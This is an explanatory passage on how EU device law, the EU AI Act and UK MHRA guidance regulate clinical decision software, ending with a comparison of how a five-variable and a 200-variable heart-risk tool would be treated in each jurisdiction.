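In the EU, software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device of at least class IIa under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. An independent organisation called a notified body must check it before sale. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

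The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for makers of high-risk systems, which include AI in a medical device that a notified body has to assess. Under Article 13, makers must design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, required input data and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients.

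Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns human oversight. Makers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not define how much transparency is enough. It also refers to tools for interpreting a system's output, so makers can apparently keep a complex model and add an explanation.

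A rule's simplicity can affect whether the AI Act applies to it. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a points score whose weights were set by a panel of doctors would fall outside it. A score with weights learned from data is harder to classify. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some basic statistical systems and some uses of regression, but set no limit on the number of variables. Even if such a score falls outside the Act, it remains subject to the Medical Device Regulation once it is built into software.

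Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses. The list includes emergency triage systems and leaves out most treatment software.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind makers of AI in medical devices. The Act originally gave them until 2 August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

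### The United Kingdom

In its guidance on software and apps, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision software as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning, and a simple calculation is enough. Software that only reproduces a paper document is usually not a device. A five-variable score can therefore become a medical device when a program adds up the points.

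Errors in simple calculations have concerned the agency before. In 2016 it warned family doctors that a fault in a widely used record system might have miscalculated some patients' risk of heart disease. The score, QRISK2, was published and well tested. The fault was in the software that fed it patients' data, so a readable formula would not have protected a doctor who saw only the final percentage.

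In Great Britain, much decision software falls into the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance. The government has planned to move some of it into higher classes, where an independent body would check it. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In June 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. These call for clear information on a device's intended use, development and performance, and on its logic when that is available, which allows for models whose logic nobody can state. The principles are not binding and do not recommend how many variables a model should use. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

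### Two tools with the same purpose

Two hypothetical programs estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Each suggests that the doctor consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, if the risk is above 10%. The first uses age, smoking, systolic blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The second uses 200 variables from the patient's record, including diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. The developers fitted both programs to patient data.

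| Situation | Five-variable score | 200-variable model |
|---|---|---|
| US, ten-year forecast | Probably left alone with good disclosure | Probably left alone with good disclosure of all 200 inputs |
| US, 24-hour forecast | Regulated device | Regulated device |
| US certified record software, until 28 December 2026 | 31 items of information | 31 items of information |
| EU device law | Device, checked by a notified body | Device, checked by a notified body |
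| EU AI Act, once in force for devices | Unclear whether it counts as AI | High-risk AI |
| UK | Device if software does the sum | Device |
| Printed card | No software to regulate | Impractical |

Meeting the requirement in the first row takes more work for the larger model. Its makers have to explain the relevance of 200 inputs to satisfy the FDA, and a single input without accepted support could turn the whole program into a regulated device. They should also tell the doctor when values are missing. If each value is missing for 2% of patients, independently of the others, the five-variable score would show a missing-value notice for about 10% of patients and the larger model for 98%, so doctors would soon learn to ignore the larger model's notice.

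These costs give makers a reason to drop inputs that add little, but not to choose five variables over 15. A large company can also bear them more easily than a university team.

Device regulation doesn't cover a score printed on a card, so a hospital could give its doctors a badly calibrated five-item score on paper without any review by a regulator. In the EU, the makers of a more accurate program would have to pay for an independent assessment.
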